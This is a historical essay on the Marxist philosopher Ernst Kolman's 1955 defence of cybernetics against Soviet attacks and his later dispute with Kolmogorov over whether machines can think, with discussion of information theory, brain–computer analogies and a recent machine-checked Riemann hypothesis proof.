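# Ernst Kolman on Whether Machines Can Think

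## The Soviet condemnation of cybernetics and Kolman's defence of it, 1948–1954

Ernst Kolman (1892–1979), Arnošt in his native Czech, was a Marxist philosopher who spent most of his working life in the Soviet Union. In November 1954, when Soviet reference books still listed cybernetics as a pseudoscience, he defended it in a lecture in Moscow, and he published the defence as an article in 1955. He thought that computers could model the quantitative side of mental processes, but he denied that this amounted to thinking. He still held this view in the 1960s, when the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had come to expect much more of machines.

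### Cybernetics and dialectical materialism

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the new science in his book *Cybernetics* (1948) and later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, summed it up as "the study of control and communication in machines and living beings". Its central idea is feedback, in which a system registers the result of its action and uses that to correct what it does next. Kolman (1956), in *Co je to kybernetika*, the Czech version of his article, took James Watt's steam-engine governor as his example. When the engine runs too fast, two spinning weights swing outwards and, through a linkage, partly close the steam valve. The engine slows, the weights drop, and the valve opens again, without anyone having to watch the speed.

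Wiener and his followers found the same pattern in living bodies and in society. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, describes how they also compared the brain with the digital computer part by part, matching memory with storage and the neuron, which either fires or does not, with a switching element that is either on or off. Wiener thought that whether such a machine thinks was a matter of definition, while Soviet philosophers treated it as a matter of doctrine.

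The doctrine was dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet state. It starts from the material unity of the world, the view that everything is matter and that a living body obeys the same physics and chemistry as a stone. But matter develops, and at certain points a gradual change in quantity ends in an abrupt change in kind, as when water grows steadily hotter and then turns to steam. Marxists call this the passage of quantity into quality, and they hold that each new level of matter has its own laws. Kolman applied the principle to life in an essay for Berg, Kol’man and Pekelis's *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (1968). He wrote that living beings obey physical and chemical laws, but not only those, and that the lower processes survive in the higher ones only as subordinate parts.

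The account of mind came from Lenin, who called the way matter registers the outside world "reflection" and regarded consciousness as its highest form. In their foreword, Berg and colleagues quote his description of consciousness as a function of "that special complex bit of matter which is called the human brain". They add that the brain is a product of social labour as well as of natural evolution, and that it is therefore meaningless to speak of intelligence outside society.

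A Soviet philosopher could therefore go wrong in opposite directions. Idealists make mind or spirit prior to matter, and vitalists put a special non-physical force into living things, so both deny the material unity of the world. Mechanists accept this unity but deny the change in kind, because they take life and mind to be nothing more than mechanical or physical processes. The doctrine had no rule for finding the point at which quantity becomes quality, so whether a large enough computer would still be only a machine needed further argument.

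It had been dangerous to be called a "mechanist" since a dispute in the 1920s. The mechanists, a group of Soviet Marxists, held that science would in time explain life through physics and chemistry and needed no separate philosophy to guide it. The philosopher Abram Deborin and his allies replied that this view left no differences between levels of matter. In April 1929 a national conference of Marxist research institutions sided with Deborin. The party turned against Deborin within two years, but it did not rehabilitate the mechanists.

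### The press campaign of 1950–1954

The attacks began in response to the January 1950 cover of *Time*, which pictured the Harvard Mark III, an early American computer, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Soviet journalists were then short of material for their quota of anti-American propaganda. In May Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, ridiculed the cover, the American talk of "thinking machines" and Wiener personally. Peters (2012) reports in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that Soviet libraries then withdrew Wiener's book from general circulation. Only secret military collections seem to have kept it. A 1951 volume grouped Wiener with Bertrand Russell and the logician Rudolf Carnap as "semantic obscurantists", who supposedly believed that thinking is nothing but operations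 with signs. The 1954 edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" meant to replace "living, thinking man" with a machine in industry and war.

The most elaborate attack was *Кому служит кибернетика* ("Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?") by "Materialist" (1953), published in *Voprosy filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy"), a leading Soviet journal. Unlike other Soviet critics, Materialist quoted Wiener's book directly. Materialist did not object to computers themselves, writing that they did in minutes what took a trained mathematician a week, that they made no mistakes, and that Soviet engineers were already using them successfully.

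Materialist objected to likening the brain to a computer. The London professor John Young had called the brain a giant computing machine with 15 billion cells, compared with 23,000 valves in the largest existing machine. A more cautious Harvard professor had put the best computer on a level with the nervous system of a flatworm. Materialist answered that the numbers were irrelevant because both men ignored a qualitative difference. A computer regulates itself only through devices that a person has designed down to the last screw, and only as that person has set it. The brain, as the physiologist Ivan Pavlov had shown, forms its reflexes in the course of evolution and of an individual life, and in humans speech adds the power to abstract and generalise.

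Materialist described a machine built by the British researcher Grey Walter, which moved towards a weak light, backed away from a strong one and steered round obstacles. Wiener had said that nothing prevents a machine from showing conditioned reflexes. Materialist replied confidently that the device was a mechanism driven by signals and had nothing in common with human reflexes. The argument is weak, because Pavlov's reflexes are also responses to signals, and Materialist gave no way to tell the two apart except that somebody had built the machine.

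Materialist wrote almost as much about machines that replace workers. Wiener had predicted that a new industrial revolution would devalue the human brain for routine work, until people of average ability had nothing to sell that anyone would buy. Materialist turned this prediction into a capitalist goal, claiming that frightened capitalists dreamed of factories run by a giant electronic brain, without workers and therefore without strikes. Materialist also thought the dream foolish, because nobody would be left to buy the goods and capitalism cannot abolish the working class without abolishing itself. This reading is unfair to Wiener, who was issuing a warning. The Soviet mathematicians who defended cybernetics in 1955 cited the same fears to present him as a critic of capitalism.

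Materialist called cybernetics "mechanicism turning into idealism". The two charges look incompatible, since a mechanist admits only matter in motion and an idealist puts mind first. Materialist called cyberneticians mechanists because they reduced thought to signalling, and accused them of going back two hundred years to Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the French author of *Man a Machine*. For the charge of idealism, Materialist borrowed from Lenin, who had described idealism as a sterile flower on the tree of knowledge that grows when one feature of knowledge is exaggerated. On this view, a principle that holds for computing machines stops being a finding about matter once someone extends it to organisms and whole societies, whatever they are made of, and becomes a formula that the world is supposed to obey. Gerovitch finds the same idea in the wider campaign, where critics called cybernetics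 idealist for treating information as non-material and for putting equations in the place of reality.

Consciousness also links the two charges. Materialist seized on an admission by the philosopher John Wisdom that cybernetics overlooks the "spiritual" side of action, and concluded that the cyberneticians had discarded consciousness because they could not ascribe it to a machine. A mechanist who does that has no material explanation of the mind and leaves the subject to the idealists. Materialist does not quite spell out this last step, but it is probably the best argument for making both charges together.

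Accounts differ on how far the campaign was directed from above. Shilov (2014), in *Reefs of Myths*, traces such campaigns to Soviet ideology's claim to exclusive authority over ideas. Only about ten articles against cybernetics appeared, but he reads them as an order from the central ideological organs to act. Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part. He describes the campaign as messy, fairly routine and motivated by anti-Americanism, and says its writers had little interest in cybernetics itself. Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the party's science department, recalled that Stalin never opposed cybernetics.

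Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("Towards the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"), goes furthest, arguing that nobody was in a position to order a nationwide campaign after Stalin died in March 1953, because his heirs were fighting over power. He suspects that the new editor of *Voprosy filosofii*, F. V. Konstantinov, wanted to mark his arrival with something striking. That may well explain Materialist's article, but it doesn't explain the attacks of 1950 to 1952, when Stalin was alive and party discipline was intact. Krushanov also repeats a story that the dictionary entry was written by Ekaterina Shkabara, an engineer who had helped to build the first Soviet computer. His source is a book that relies on unnamed informants, so the story is weak evidence. It is less odd than it sounds, though, because The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet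 Union* names Shkabara among the scientists who denounced Wiener in print while doing work that was cybernetic in all but name.

Historians disagree about how much harm the condemnation did, partly because they are measuring different things. Krushanov looks for consequences of the 1953 article and sees none. Computer building certainly did not suffer. The government had secretly ordered two large digital machines in January 1950, four months before Agapov's article, and the military wanted them badly. Gerovitch looks at research that never started. To protect their machines, Soviet computer specialists left cybernetics undefended and presented computing as a purely technical business. They therefore confined computers largely to mathematical physics and gave up modelling in biology and the social sciences, which put the question of whether a computer could serve as a model of the brain off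 limits.

### Kolman and the lecture of November 1954

Kolman was an unlikely defender of cybernetics. Born in Prague, he reached Russia as a prisoner of war, joined the Bolsheviks and by the 1930s was policing Soviet science for the party. He took over the Moscow Mathematical Society after the secret police had arrested its president, Dmitri Egorov, and historians attribute to him the anonymous *Pravda* articles of 1936 against the mathematician Nikolai Luzin. Peters records that Kolman's victims called him the "dark angel", and that some blame his diatribes for keeping Kolmogorov from linking biology and mathematics before Wiener did. After the war the party sent him to Prague, where he criticised the Czechoslovak leadership in 1948. The Soviet authorities recalled him and imprisoned him for some years, in a labour camp according to Peters, or in Moscow's Lubyanka prison according to other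 accounts. He left for Sweden in 1976. In a memoir published three years after his death, he admitted, without giving details, that he had misjudged the most important facts and sacrificed everyone to his illusions.

In November 1954 Kolman spoke on cybernetics at the Academy of Social Sciences, where the party trained its ideologists. He attacked the suppression of the subject, shocking an audience that had expected the usual denunciation. He then took his text to *Voprosy filosofii*, which had published Materialist a year earlier. It appeared there in the summer of 1955.

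Kolman wrote about the period in "The Adventure of Cybernetics in the Soviet Union", which the journal *Minerva* published in 1978. He was writing twenty-four years later, as an exile with a great deal to live down, so his account of his own part needs checking against the dates. According to Peters, the military engineer Anatoly Kitov found Wiener's book in a secret library in 1952 and decided that it was serious science. That same year, he and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov offered *Voprosy filosofii* an article. The editors sent them to the party's science officials, who agreed that the attitude to cybernetics had to change but wanted public lectures first, and the two men spent 1953 and 1954 giving them. The reversal was therefore already under way when Kolman gave his lecture. It took less courage than the scene suggests if he knew of these arrangements, but if he didn't, he was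 taking a considerable risk for a man not long out of prison.

Kolman's 1968 essay is philosophical and doesn't help establish the events, but it shows how little his view of machines had changed. He still traced the idea that man is a machine to La Mettrie, and still insisted that even a self-improving machine owes its powers to its designer's plan. Materialist had made both points in 1953.

Kitov and Lyapunov therefore came first, but Kolman added a philosopher's authority. The mathematicians kept their language technical and told readers to take the comparison of brain and machine "from a functional point of view". Kolman, whom Peters calls the first ideologue to defend cybernetics, answered the ideological charge directly. He opened the printed text by naming Materialist's article and granting that it and others like it had fairly criticised the American publicity, including the claim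 that electronic machines could replace human mental work. He thus accepted the critics' objection to the thinking machine while defending cybernetics as a science. Calling the whole field a mystification was too easy, he wrote. He argued that the enemy would hardly build institutes, hold congresses and found journals just to discredit Pavlov, when idealist propaganda would do the job more cheaply.

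## Kolman's 1955 article: the computer as an analogy of the brain

Kolman had granted the critics that machines do not replace human thought, but he still had to explain what cybernetics studied and why comparing a computer with a brain was not mechanism. He did this in "What Is Cybernetics?", in the fourth issue of *Voprosy filosofii* for 1955. The 1956 Czech version is a free translation that omits a passage on information and entropy. In a note, the translator instead refers readers to the companion article from the same Soviet issue, Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov's *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (1956) ("Key Features of Cybernetics").

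### Different processes with the same form

Kolman defined cybernetics as the study of processes that differ in essence but agree in quantitative form, so that a single theory can cover them. His precedent was the theory of oscillations, which uses the same mathematics to describe vibrations in sound, light, electric current and earthquakes. He also found oscillations in economics, citing a letter in which Marx told Engels that he hoped to work out the main laws of crises from the rise and fall of prices. Cybernetics would provide a similar common theory for information and control.

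The words about essence mattered most to a Soviet reader. Pospelov and Fet (1998), in *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia*, attribute the restrictions on Wiener's book to its conflict with the Marxist view that higher forms of matter cannot be reduced to lower ones. Kolman's definition is consistent with this view because it allows two processes to obey the same equation and still belong to different levels of matter.

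Kolman illustrated "information" with a picture hidden in a book of 1,024 pages. A reader who turns the pages one at a time needs 1,024 yes-or-no answers if the picture is on the last page. A reader who asks which half of the book contains it, then which half of that half, and so on, needs only ten, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one page. The number is the same whatever the picture shows. (It doesn't measure effort, since this reader would still have to flick through 512 pages to answer the first question.)

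Sobolev and colleagues give the general rule. A choice among *n* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *n* units of information, which for the book is log₂ 1,024 = 10. When some possibilities are more likely than others, the measure becomes the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Entropy is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. If the picture is three times as likely to be in the first half of the book as in the second, H is about 9.8 instead of 10. The formula does not depend on what the picture means, although its meaning is most of what a human reader would think about.

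Kolman's clearest example of shared form is an electrical circuit. X = 0 means that current passes through a part of the circuit, and X = 1 means that it does not. Two parts in series block the current if either of them blocks it, and two parts in parallel block it only if both do. These are the rules for "or" and "and" in formal logic, so an engineer can plan a ship's wiring with symbols instead of trying out variants on a small model. Although the likeness is exact, it is not a reason to say that the wiring can reason.

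Kolman added that formal logic is itself limited, because it cannot handle dialectical contradiction and leads to paradoxes when people apply it too broadly. He did not go on to argue that a machine built on formal logic therefore cannot think dialectically.

### Modelling without mechanism

According to Kolman, the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*'s entry on analogy treated analogies as a source of guesses that need checking, and gave only bad examples. He replied that scientific analogies also exist. For political cover, he cited Stalin, who had compared Russia at the start of the twentieth century with Germany in the 1840s, each as the centre of the revolutionary movement.

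Kolman's better example was the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who relied heavily on an analogy between the electromagnetic field and an incompressible fluid. Many electromagnetic phenomena follow the same quantitative laws as phenomena in such a fluid, though Maxwell stressed that electricity is not a fluid. Kolman saw nothing mechanistic or idealist in using this analogy.

Kolman considers an analogy sound under two conditions. Its user must remember that the things compared differ in kind, however closely their quantities agree. The likeness must also come from the inner workings of both things, since features can match by chance. Even a sound analogy is approximate and holds only within limits.

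The first condition requires only caution, and Maxwell's disclaimer meets it. The second is harder to meet because it requires some evidence that the likeness is deep, and for this Kolman turned to the nerve impulse. The Soviet biophysicist Lazarev had proposed in 1916 that excitation in living tissue begins when the concentration of free ions changes by a certain amount. Kolman wrote that countless experiments had confirmed this and had also shown that tissue follows an "all or nothing" law, responding fully or not at all. He concluded that in both the nervous system and the computer, electromagnetic processes run through a network whose elements are either on or off.

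That likeness is real but limited. Sobolev and colleagues also compare the neuron with a relay, but they describe what the comparison leaves out. After firing, a neuron cannot fire again for a short time. Whether it fires depends on how many signals reach it together, and perhaps on their frequency and spatial arrangement, and some connections inhibit it. They call even this description very schematic.

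Kolman stressed the electromagnetic nature of both processes, which is also odd, because his own definition allows cybernetic processes to have very different material bases, and a relay can just as well be mechanical. He probably wanted a physical foundation because Materialist had accused the cyberneticians of idealism for separating a principle from the matter in which it held.

Kolman then turned the accusation around. He argued that because physical laws also operate in living organisms, those who deny any analogy between organic and inorganic processes are often concealing a new vitalism.

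The charge mostly does not apply to Materialist, whose reasons for separating brain and computer (evolution, individual experience and speech) were not vitalist. It is a fairer reply to the psychologists. Kolman complained that Soviet psychology textbooks were vague about the physiology of memory and that their authors refused to consider mathematical methods. He wanted psychologists to use those methods again, but without the aptitude testing of the 1930s or the approach of Nicolas Rashevsky's American school, which he thought reduced biology, psychology and sociology to differential and integral equations. He gave no rule for distinguishing equations that describe a mental process from those that reduce it.

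### The maze mouse and the fifty syllables

Kolman applied his distinction to a toy that an English firm, "Berkley", rented to schools. Partitions divided an open aluminium box into 25 cells. An iron mouse with a tail and whiskers stood in one cell, with an iron piece of bacon in the cell farthest from it. An electronic machine stood some distance away. When someone switched it on, the mouse wandered from cell to cell and reached the bacon after 120 seconds. On the second run, it took the shortest route and reached the bacon in 15 seconds.

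The toy closely resembles Theseus, a mouse that the American engineer Claude Shannon built at Bell Labs. Time's *Mouse with a Memory* describes the same aluminium walls and a second run of 12 to 15 seconds. It says the mouse's "brains", an array of relays, were under the floor. In *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, Sugimoto describes a five-by-five maze, which matches Kolman's 25 cells. Kolman had probably read about a copy, or read a second-hand account of Shannon's machine.

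The firm claimed in its prospectus that the toy showed how conditioned reflexes form. The machine, rather than the mouse, had supposedly acquired such a reflex and therefore had a memory. Kolman called this absurd. He accepted, however, that lasting electromagnetic connections had formed in the machine, so that the mouse no longer made unnecessary movements. This is close to a Pavlovian description of a dog without the word "reflex", since Pavlov himself explained conditioned reflexes by connections that form in the nervous system.

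His second case concerned human memory. People memorize fifty random syllables, and an experimenter tests them every few days on how many they still know. Individuals differ, but the averages over many people give a regular curve of forgetting. Kolman found it remarkable that theory alone could also produce this curve. The Czech text does not include the derivation, but a simple model shows how one might work. If people lost a fifth of the remaining syllables between one test and the next, they would know 50, then 40, then 32, then about 26. Radioactive decay follows the same kind of law, so a process can fit such a curve without involving memory.

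Kolman also explained where the analogy with a computer fails. The parts of a machine, including its store, must have characteristics that do not change over time. People form logical links even between nonsense syllables, so the way they remember and forget does change, and the fraction lost would not stay at the simple model's one fifth. Information theory therefore gives only a first approximation to human memory, but he still thought this approximation useful, for example in medical diagnosis.

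The example is a little awkward for Kolman, because a memory store that keeps everything has no forgetting curve. The same mathematics describes loss in people and in the inanimate process, and the computer adds little to the comparison.

Here Kolman also seems to contradict himself. Soon after ridiculing the idea that the maze machine has a memory, he wrote that it was no accident that engineers called the computer's store "memory" and that no better term existed. A partial defence is that he immediately protested against treating the processes in the brain and the machine as identical, so he may have accepted "memory" as an analogy while rejecting the prospectus's claim that the maze machine literally had one.

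But if the word "memory" suits the computer's store, it suits the maze machine at least as well. A 1955 computer stored the program and data that people gave it and the results of its calculations. The maze machine built up its record by trial and error, which is closer to what an animal does. Sugimoto reports that Bell Labs first regarded Shannon's machines as experiments for telephone switching, especially for its memory units. Kolman saw the maze machine as the forerunner of a telephone exchange that would record which numbers a subscriber called most often and connect them faster. Such an exchange would have a memory in the same sense that he allowed to computers.

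Kolman's only specific reason for separating human memory from machine memory was that human memory changes with time. Sobolev and colleagues weaken this argument by describing a program that, with no change to the hardware, responds to a signal more reliably the more often it occurs and can "forget" the response if the signal is absent for long enough.

### What machines can do for mathematicians

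Kolman was enthusiastic about computers as calculators. Solving the equations for a 24-hour weather forecast by ordinary methods took about two weeks, by which time the forecast was useless, but a machine needed only about two hours. He also thought he could prove a limit to what machines would do in mathematics. His proof drew on the theory of algorithms, to which the Soviet mathematicians Markov, Novikov and Shanin had contributed.

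An algorithm is a fixed procedure, such as long division, that solves every problem of a given type. Mathematicians had proved that some classes of problems have no such procedure. Kolman took this to mean that each problem in such a class needs its own solution, and concluded that no machine could entirely replace a mathematician.

The theorem is sound, but the conclusion also assumes that human mathematicians can solve, one by one, the problems on which an algorithm fails, which nobody had proved. A person who followed a fixed method would face the same limit as the machine, and a machine can also try different methods on different problems.

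Kolmogorov made the essential objection in his 1961 lecture on automata and life, which Berg and colleagues reprinted, though he was answering a closely related argument and did not name Kolman. In any sufficiently rich formal system, mathematicians can pose meaningful questions that cannot be answered within the system. Some people inferred that working through the system was a job for machines and that only humans could find the right answer. Kolmogorov replied that they were idealising human thought so much that it would be easy to prove that people cannot think either. They assumed that humans could answer any question correctly and carry out formal calculations of unlimited length. He joked that humanity would have to settle other stars and hand its unfinished calculations down to its descendants to meet this standard.

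The reply works equally well against Kolman. If "entirely replace" means solving every problem in an unsolvable class, no machine can do it, but we have no reason to think a mathematician can either. If it means doing what mathematicians actually do, the theorem is irrelevant.

Kolman also wrote that machines could of course not decide whether the many unproved conjectures in number theory were true, though they could make them considerably more credible. He seems to have had in mind a machine that checks one case after another. He overlooked that even such a machine could disprove a conjecture about all numbers by finding a single counterexample. For example, it would disprove Goldbach's conjecture if it found an even number greater than two that was not the sum of two primes.

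The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far events have overtaken Kolman. It states that the zeta function's infinitely many non-trivial zeros all lie on one line. On 13 November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention on the social network Mathstodon to a project that had verified the hypothesis up to a height of 100 million in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took more than 240,000 hours of processor time, and theHigherGeometer remarked that the result had never been in doubt. The verification covers a great many zeros but leaves infinitely many unchecked, which is roughly the help Kolman expected from machines.

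A week later the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis, in 17 million lines of Lean. Breitner, who created one of the programs that checked the proof, calls it "AI-written" in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

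Kolman was therefore wrong that machines cannot settle such conjectures. He could still have pointed out that people posed the problem and experts vetted its formal statement, but his 1955 claim was about what a machine can decide, not who sets its tasks. The theorems about unsolvable classes still hold, since they never ruled out an answer to a single question such as the Riemann hypothesis.

### Organs of the brain

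Kolman ended the article by drawing on Marx. He wrote that technology had extended the human hand, from the Stone Age flint to the combine harvester, and was now also becoming an extension of the brain. He denied that this was idealism, because the brain is as material as the hand. Marx had written in his *Grundrisse* notebooks that nature builds no locomotives, railways or telegraphs, and had called such things organs of the human brain, made by the human hand. Kolman suggested Marx probably meant that the brain, like the hand, could be extended within certain limits.

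That reading is generous. A locomotive does no mental work, so when Marx called it an organ of the brain he more likely meant that human knowledge had gone into making it. The quotation was still useful to Kolman, because it made the computer respectable and classed it as a tool, and nobody expects tools to think. Kolman also wrote that machines were beginning to replace some mental functions, and even that Watt's governor did mental work that a person would otherwise have to do. He evidently meant that the machine produces a result that a person would need to think to produce.

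Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov reached much the same conclusion in the companion article. They wrote that a machine can no more replace the brain than an excavator can replace the hands, and that the brain's capacity for endless self-development "will never be fully realized in a machine" (English translation introduced by Flores (2022) in *Soviet Cybernetics*). But they were more relaxed about comparing the two. Where Kolman laughed at the maze machine's conditioned reflexes, they said that computers could carry out processes similar to the formation of such reflexes. They also listed differences that an engineer could investigate. For instance, the brain keeps working when individual cells fail, while one bad contact among hundreds of thousands can stop a computer.

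They also explained human creativity differently from Kolman. They attributed its richness to the huge number of nerve cells and possible connections between them. That makes the difference between brain and machine one of quantity, which a large enough machine might overcome, despite their "never". Kolman thought the difference was one of kind, so a bigger computer would not have changed his mind.

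## The dispute with Kolmogorov over thinking automata, 1961–1968

Kolman's most serious opponent was Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians. On 6 April 1961 Kolmogorov gave a lecture, "Automata and Life", at Moscow State University. He had planned it for the staff and postgraduates of his faculty, but it became a public event. His colleague N. G. Rychkova wrote a popular version, which the magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth") printed that autumn. Berg and colleagues printed Kolman's reply directly after it in their 1968 collection.

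### Kolmogorov's definition of thinking

Engels had defined life as the form of existence of protein bodies. Kolmogorov thought this definition was correct as long as people knew only life on Earth. But space travellers might meet living and even thinking beings with a quite different structure, perhaps that of a mould spread over rocks. To recognise them, scientists would need definitions of life and thought that did not mention protein.

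Kolmogorov proposed a functional definition of thinking, based on what a system can do and not on what it is made of. For example, any material system with which we can sensibly discuss problems of modern science or literature would count as thinking. He argued that if we accept this definition, we must also accept that people can in principle create artificial thinking beings. A critic who rejects the definition can therefore reject the conclusion too.

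Kolmogorov chose this kind of definition because we learn what a cat or a dog wants by watching it, and because he saw the objective study of behaviour as a continuation of Pavlov's programme. He warned that anyone who denies that will, thought and emotion can have exact scientific definitions has no defence against solipsism, the view that only one's own mind certainly exists. He did not think the work would be easy. An alien watching human society would soon understand what a railway timetable is for, because people who lose theirs miss the train. But it would struggle to understand a concert, where a crowd sits still while a few people on a platform make disorderly movements, and then everybody goes home.

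In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing had already replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Kolmogorov found Turing's question simpler than his own but not quite the right one, because he also wanted to know about minds as highly organised as ours but unlike them. The Czech philosopher Tondl (1963), in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* ("On the Discussion of the Prospects of Cybernetics"), objected that a person may be wrongly convinced that a machine thinks. The objection also has some force against Kolmogorov, since somebody has to judge whether a discussion is sensible.

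Kolmogorov also claimed that a system of very many elements, each working in a purely "arithmetical" way, can acquire qualitatively new properties. This is the passage of quantity into quality, and he tried to say what counts as a large quantity. Three two-way switches have 2³ = 8 combined positions. A lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for connecting the switches to the lamp, and a patient person can write them all down. With five switches there are 2³² rules, more than four billion. He called three a small number for a human being because we can list all the ways of connecting three elements. A thousand is a medium number because we can list the elements but not all the ways of connecting them. A number such as 10¹⁰⁰ is large because we can invent labels for that many things but never go through them.

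Kolmogorov concluded that the dialectic of large numbers, not of infinity, is what matters in the study of life. His scheme explains how a finite machine made of simple, fully understood parts can behave in ways that nobody could work out by checking every case, but it does not show that any of this behavior is thinking.

Some sceptics said that no machine could have as many elements as the brain. Kolmogorov answered that conscious thought handles surprisingly little information. A slalom racer takes in and processes more in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of intense work. A model of conscious thought might therefore need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain.

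Kolmogorov was much less impressed by the machines of his day. One kind "composed" music from a store of perhaps seventy songs. It took four notes from one song, found every song that contained the same four notes in the same order, chose one at random and copied its next note. Then it repeated the search with the latest four notes. Kolmogorov pointed out that if such a machine searched with seven notes, it would reproduce one of the stored songs to the end, because two songs hardly ever share seven notes in a row. If it searched with two, so many different notes could follow that the result would be a cacophony. He scorned writers who seriously claimed that the longer search produced classical music and the shorter one jazz.

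Kolmogorov complained that music-composing machines modelled only external features, since nobody yet understood how beings that want music differ from beings that do not. This complaint fits a little poorly with a purely functional definition, under which a good enough imitation ought to count. He could reply that a composer does much more than produce tunes, and that the machine reproduced almost none of the rest. He also thought that cybernetics had so far studied only the two extremes of mental life, the conditioned reflex and formal logic, and hardly any of the enormous area between them.

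### The letter to Berg

Kolmogorov knew that his theses were politically delicate. Before the magazine printed Rychkova's version, he had to explain himself to Aksel Berg, the admiral and radio engineer who headed the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics. He set out the theses in a letter to Berg and predicted that they would cause great disputes. He wrote that the anxiety about the article came from what he had said, not from any defect in Rychkova's account, in which he found nothing "criminal". But he had agreed with the editors to listen to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, if Keldysh thought it quite inadmissible to print a popular account before Kolmogorov had published a more substantial one.

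Kolmogorov sent a copy to Berg's deputy, Aleksei Lyapunov, and wrote in an accompanying note that he now doubted whether it had been wise to include the thesis about the modest achievements of existing machines. He had meant that thesis for discussion among cyberneticists and could only hope for Berg's wisdom. He was prepared to defend the theory of thinking automata in public, but he probably feared that opponents of cybernetics would use his criticism against the whole field.

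Berg did not accept the theory, and wrote in 1962 that machines did not think and never would, because only the combinations of living nerve cells that form the human brain can think. Nevertheless, Berg and Kol'man (1963) opened their collection *The possible and the impossible in cybernetics* with Kolmogorov's theses and ended it with an article by Berg.

By then the dispute had reached the newspapers. *Soviet Cybernetics Technology* (Ware and Holland, 1963) includes a translation of a West German survey of the dispute. Kolmogorov had written in a supplement to *Izvestia* that machines might one day surpass humans and build their own descendants. In May 1962 the critic B. Byalik replied in the *Literary Gazette* under the title "Comrades, Is This Serious?" The mathematician Sergei Sobolev answered within days that it was very serious, and that cybernetic machines were "people of the future".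 Sobolev had been far more doubtful in his 1955 article with Kitov and Lyapunov.

### Kolman's reply

In the 1970 English translation, Kolman's reply is titled "Once More on a Sense of Size", under the heading "Machine Cannot Live, and Mold Cannot Think!" The Russian phrase was probably *chuvstvo mery*, a sense of proportion. *Mera*, or "measure", is also the Marxist term for the range within which a thing can change in quantity and still remain what it is. Kolman therefore seems to be accusing Kolmogorov of getting carried away and ignoring a boundary. "Once more" suggests that Kolman had made the case before.

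Kolman began with history, which he thought the believers in thinking machines had left out. He contrasted human beings, who are made of living cells and are a product of natural evolution, with machines, which are made of valves and transistors and are a product of human social labour. He added that the two had developed over incomparable lengths of time.

All this is true, but a difference in origin does not prove a difference in ability. Engels was impressed that chemists could make alizarin, the red dye of the madder root, from coal tar, and the dye colours cloth equally well either way. Kolman could reply that alizarin is the same substance in both cases, whereas a brain and a computer consist of different materials. Tondl's example of an artificial kidney meets that reply better. When doctors say that it has the same properties as a natural kidney, they mean that it can take over the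 kidney's work with little risk to the patient, not that it has the same shape or structure.

Tondl used the distinction between function and material to explain why the two sides kept failing to address each other's arguments. The engineers Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky had objected to Kolmogorov that automata would solve more and more intellectual problems, but in ways less and less like human thought. Tondl compared this with the history of tools, where the stone hammer resembles a fist but the steam hammer hardly does. Kolmogorov could accept all of this, because he was talking about what automata would achieve. But Tondl also doubted that a functional definition is always enough. For a kidney, the patient's health determines which properties matter. Nothing determines as clearly which properties matter for thinking, so Kolman could still defend his position if he could say what a functional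 definition leaves out.

The argument from material also conflicts with what Kolman wrote about aliens. He allowed that highly organised beings might consist of silicon instead of carbon, or of forms of matter unknown to us. If they regulated their own exchange of matter with their surroundings and transformed those surroundings by something like labour, they could develop reflection to an extremely high degree. He denied only that we could assume their minds were like ours or model them with our automata. So even on Kolman's view, a mind does not require earthly living cells, and his argument against thinking machines has to rest on self-maintenance and labour.

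### Programs and purposes

Kolman granted that machines could write their own programs and form scientific hypotheses, but he insisted that they did so only because people had programmed them to. He also quoted Kolmogorov's own earlier article for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, in which Kolmogorov had written that even the most complex machines perform only auxiliary operations, for purposes that people have set. Kolman thought these words were still valid.

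Turing had answered an older form of this objection in 1950. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught, or from following well-known general principles. He added that machines often surprised him, because people do not see all the consequences of the instructions they give.

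The reply to Kolman succeeds as far as ability is concerned. A pupil who learned chess entirely from a teacher can still beat the teacher. If a program that forms hypotheses has merely inherited its power from a programmer, then a scientist has inherited much of hers from parents, schools and evolution. The fact that a machine was programmed explains how its ability arose, but doesn't settle whether it is an ability to think.

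Kolman's point about purposes is harder to answer. A pupil can lose interest in chess, but machines of the 1960s had no interests. Kolmogorov's lecture contains part of an answer. He asked who had set the purposes of living things. Nobody did, unless we say that the evolving system set them for itself. He wanted cybernetics to study how ordinary causes could produce a system that acts purposefully. If blind causes can produce such a system, an engineer might be able to build one deliberately. But neither man had an example of a machine with purposes of its own.

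### Where a machine ends

Kolman accused his opponents of defining words too broadly. He wrote that dogs and chairs are both "four-legged", and a capitalist and a worker are both "producers", but that such definitions hide the differences that matter. He argued that one could equally call the universe a clock and then ask who made it.

This is a fair warning, since a definition can be too wide to be useful. But having four legs is a single superficial feature, while discussing science or literature sensibly draws on memory, language, inference and some knowledge of the world. Kolman would have had to show that a system could do all this and still lack thought.

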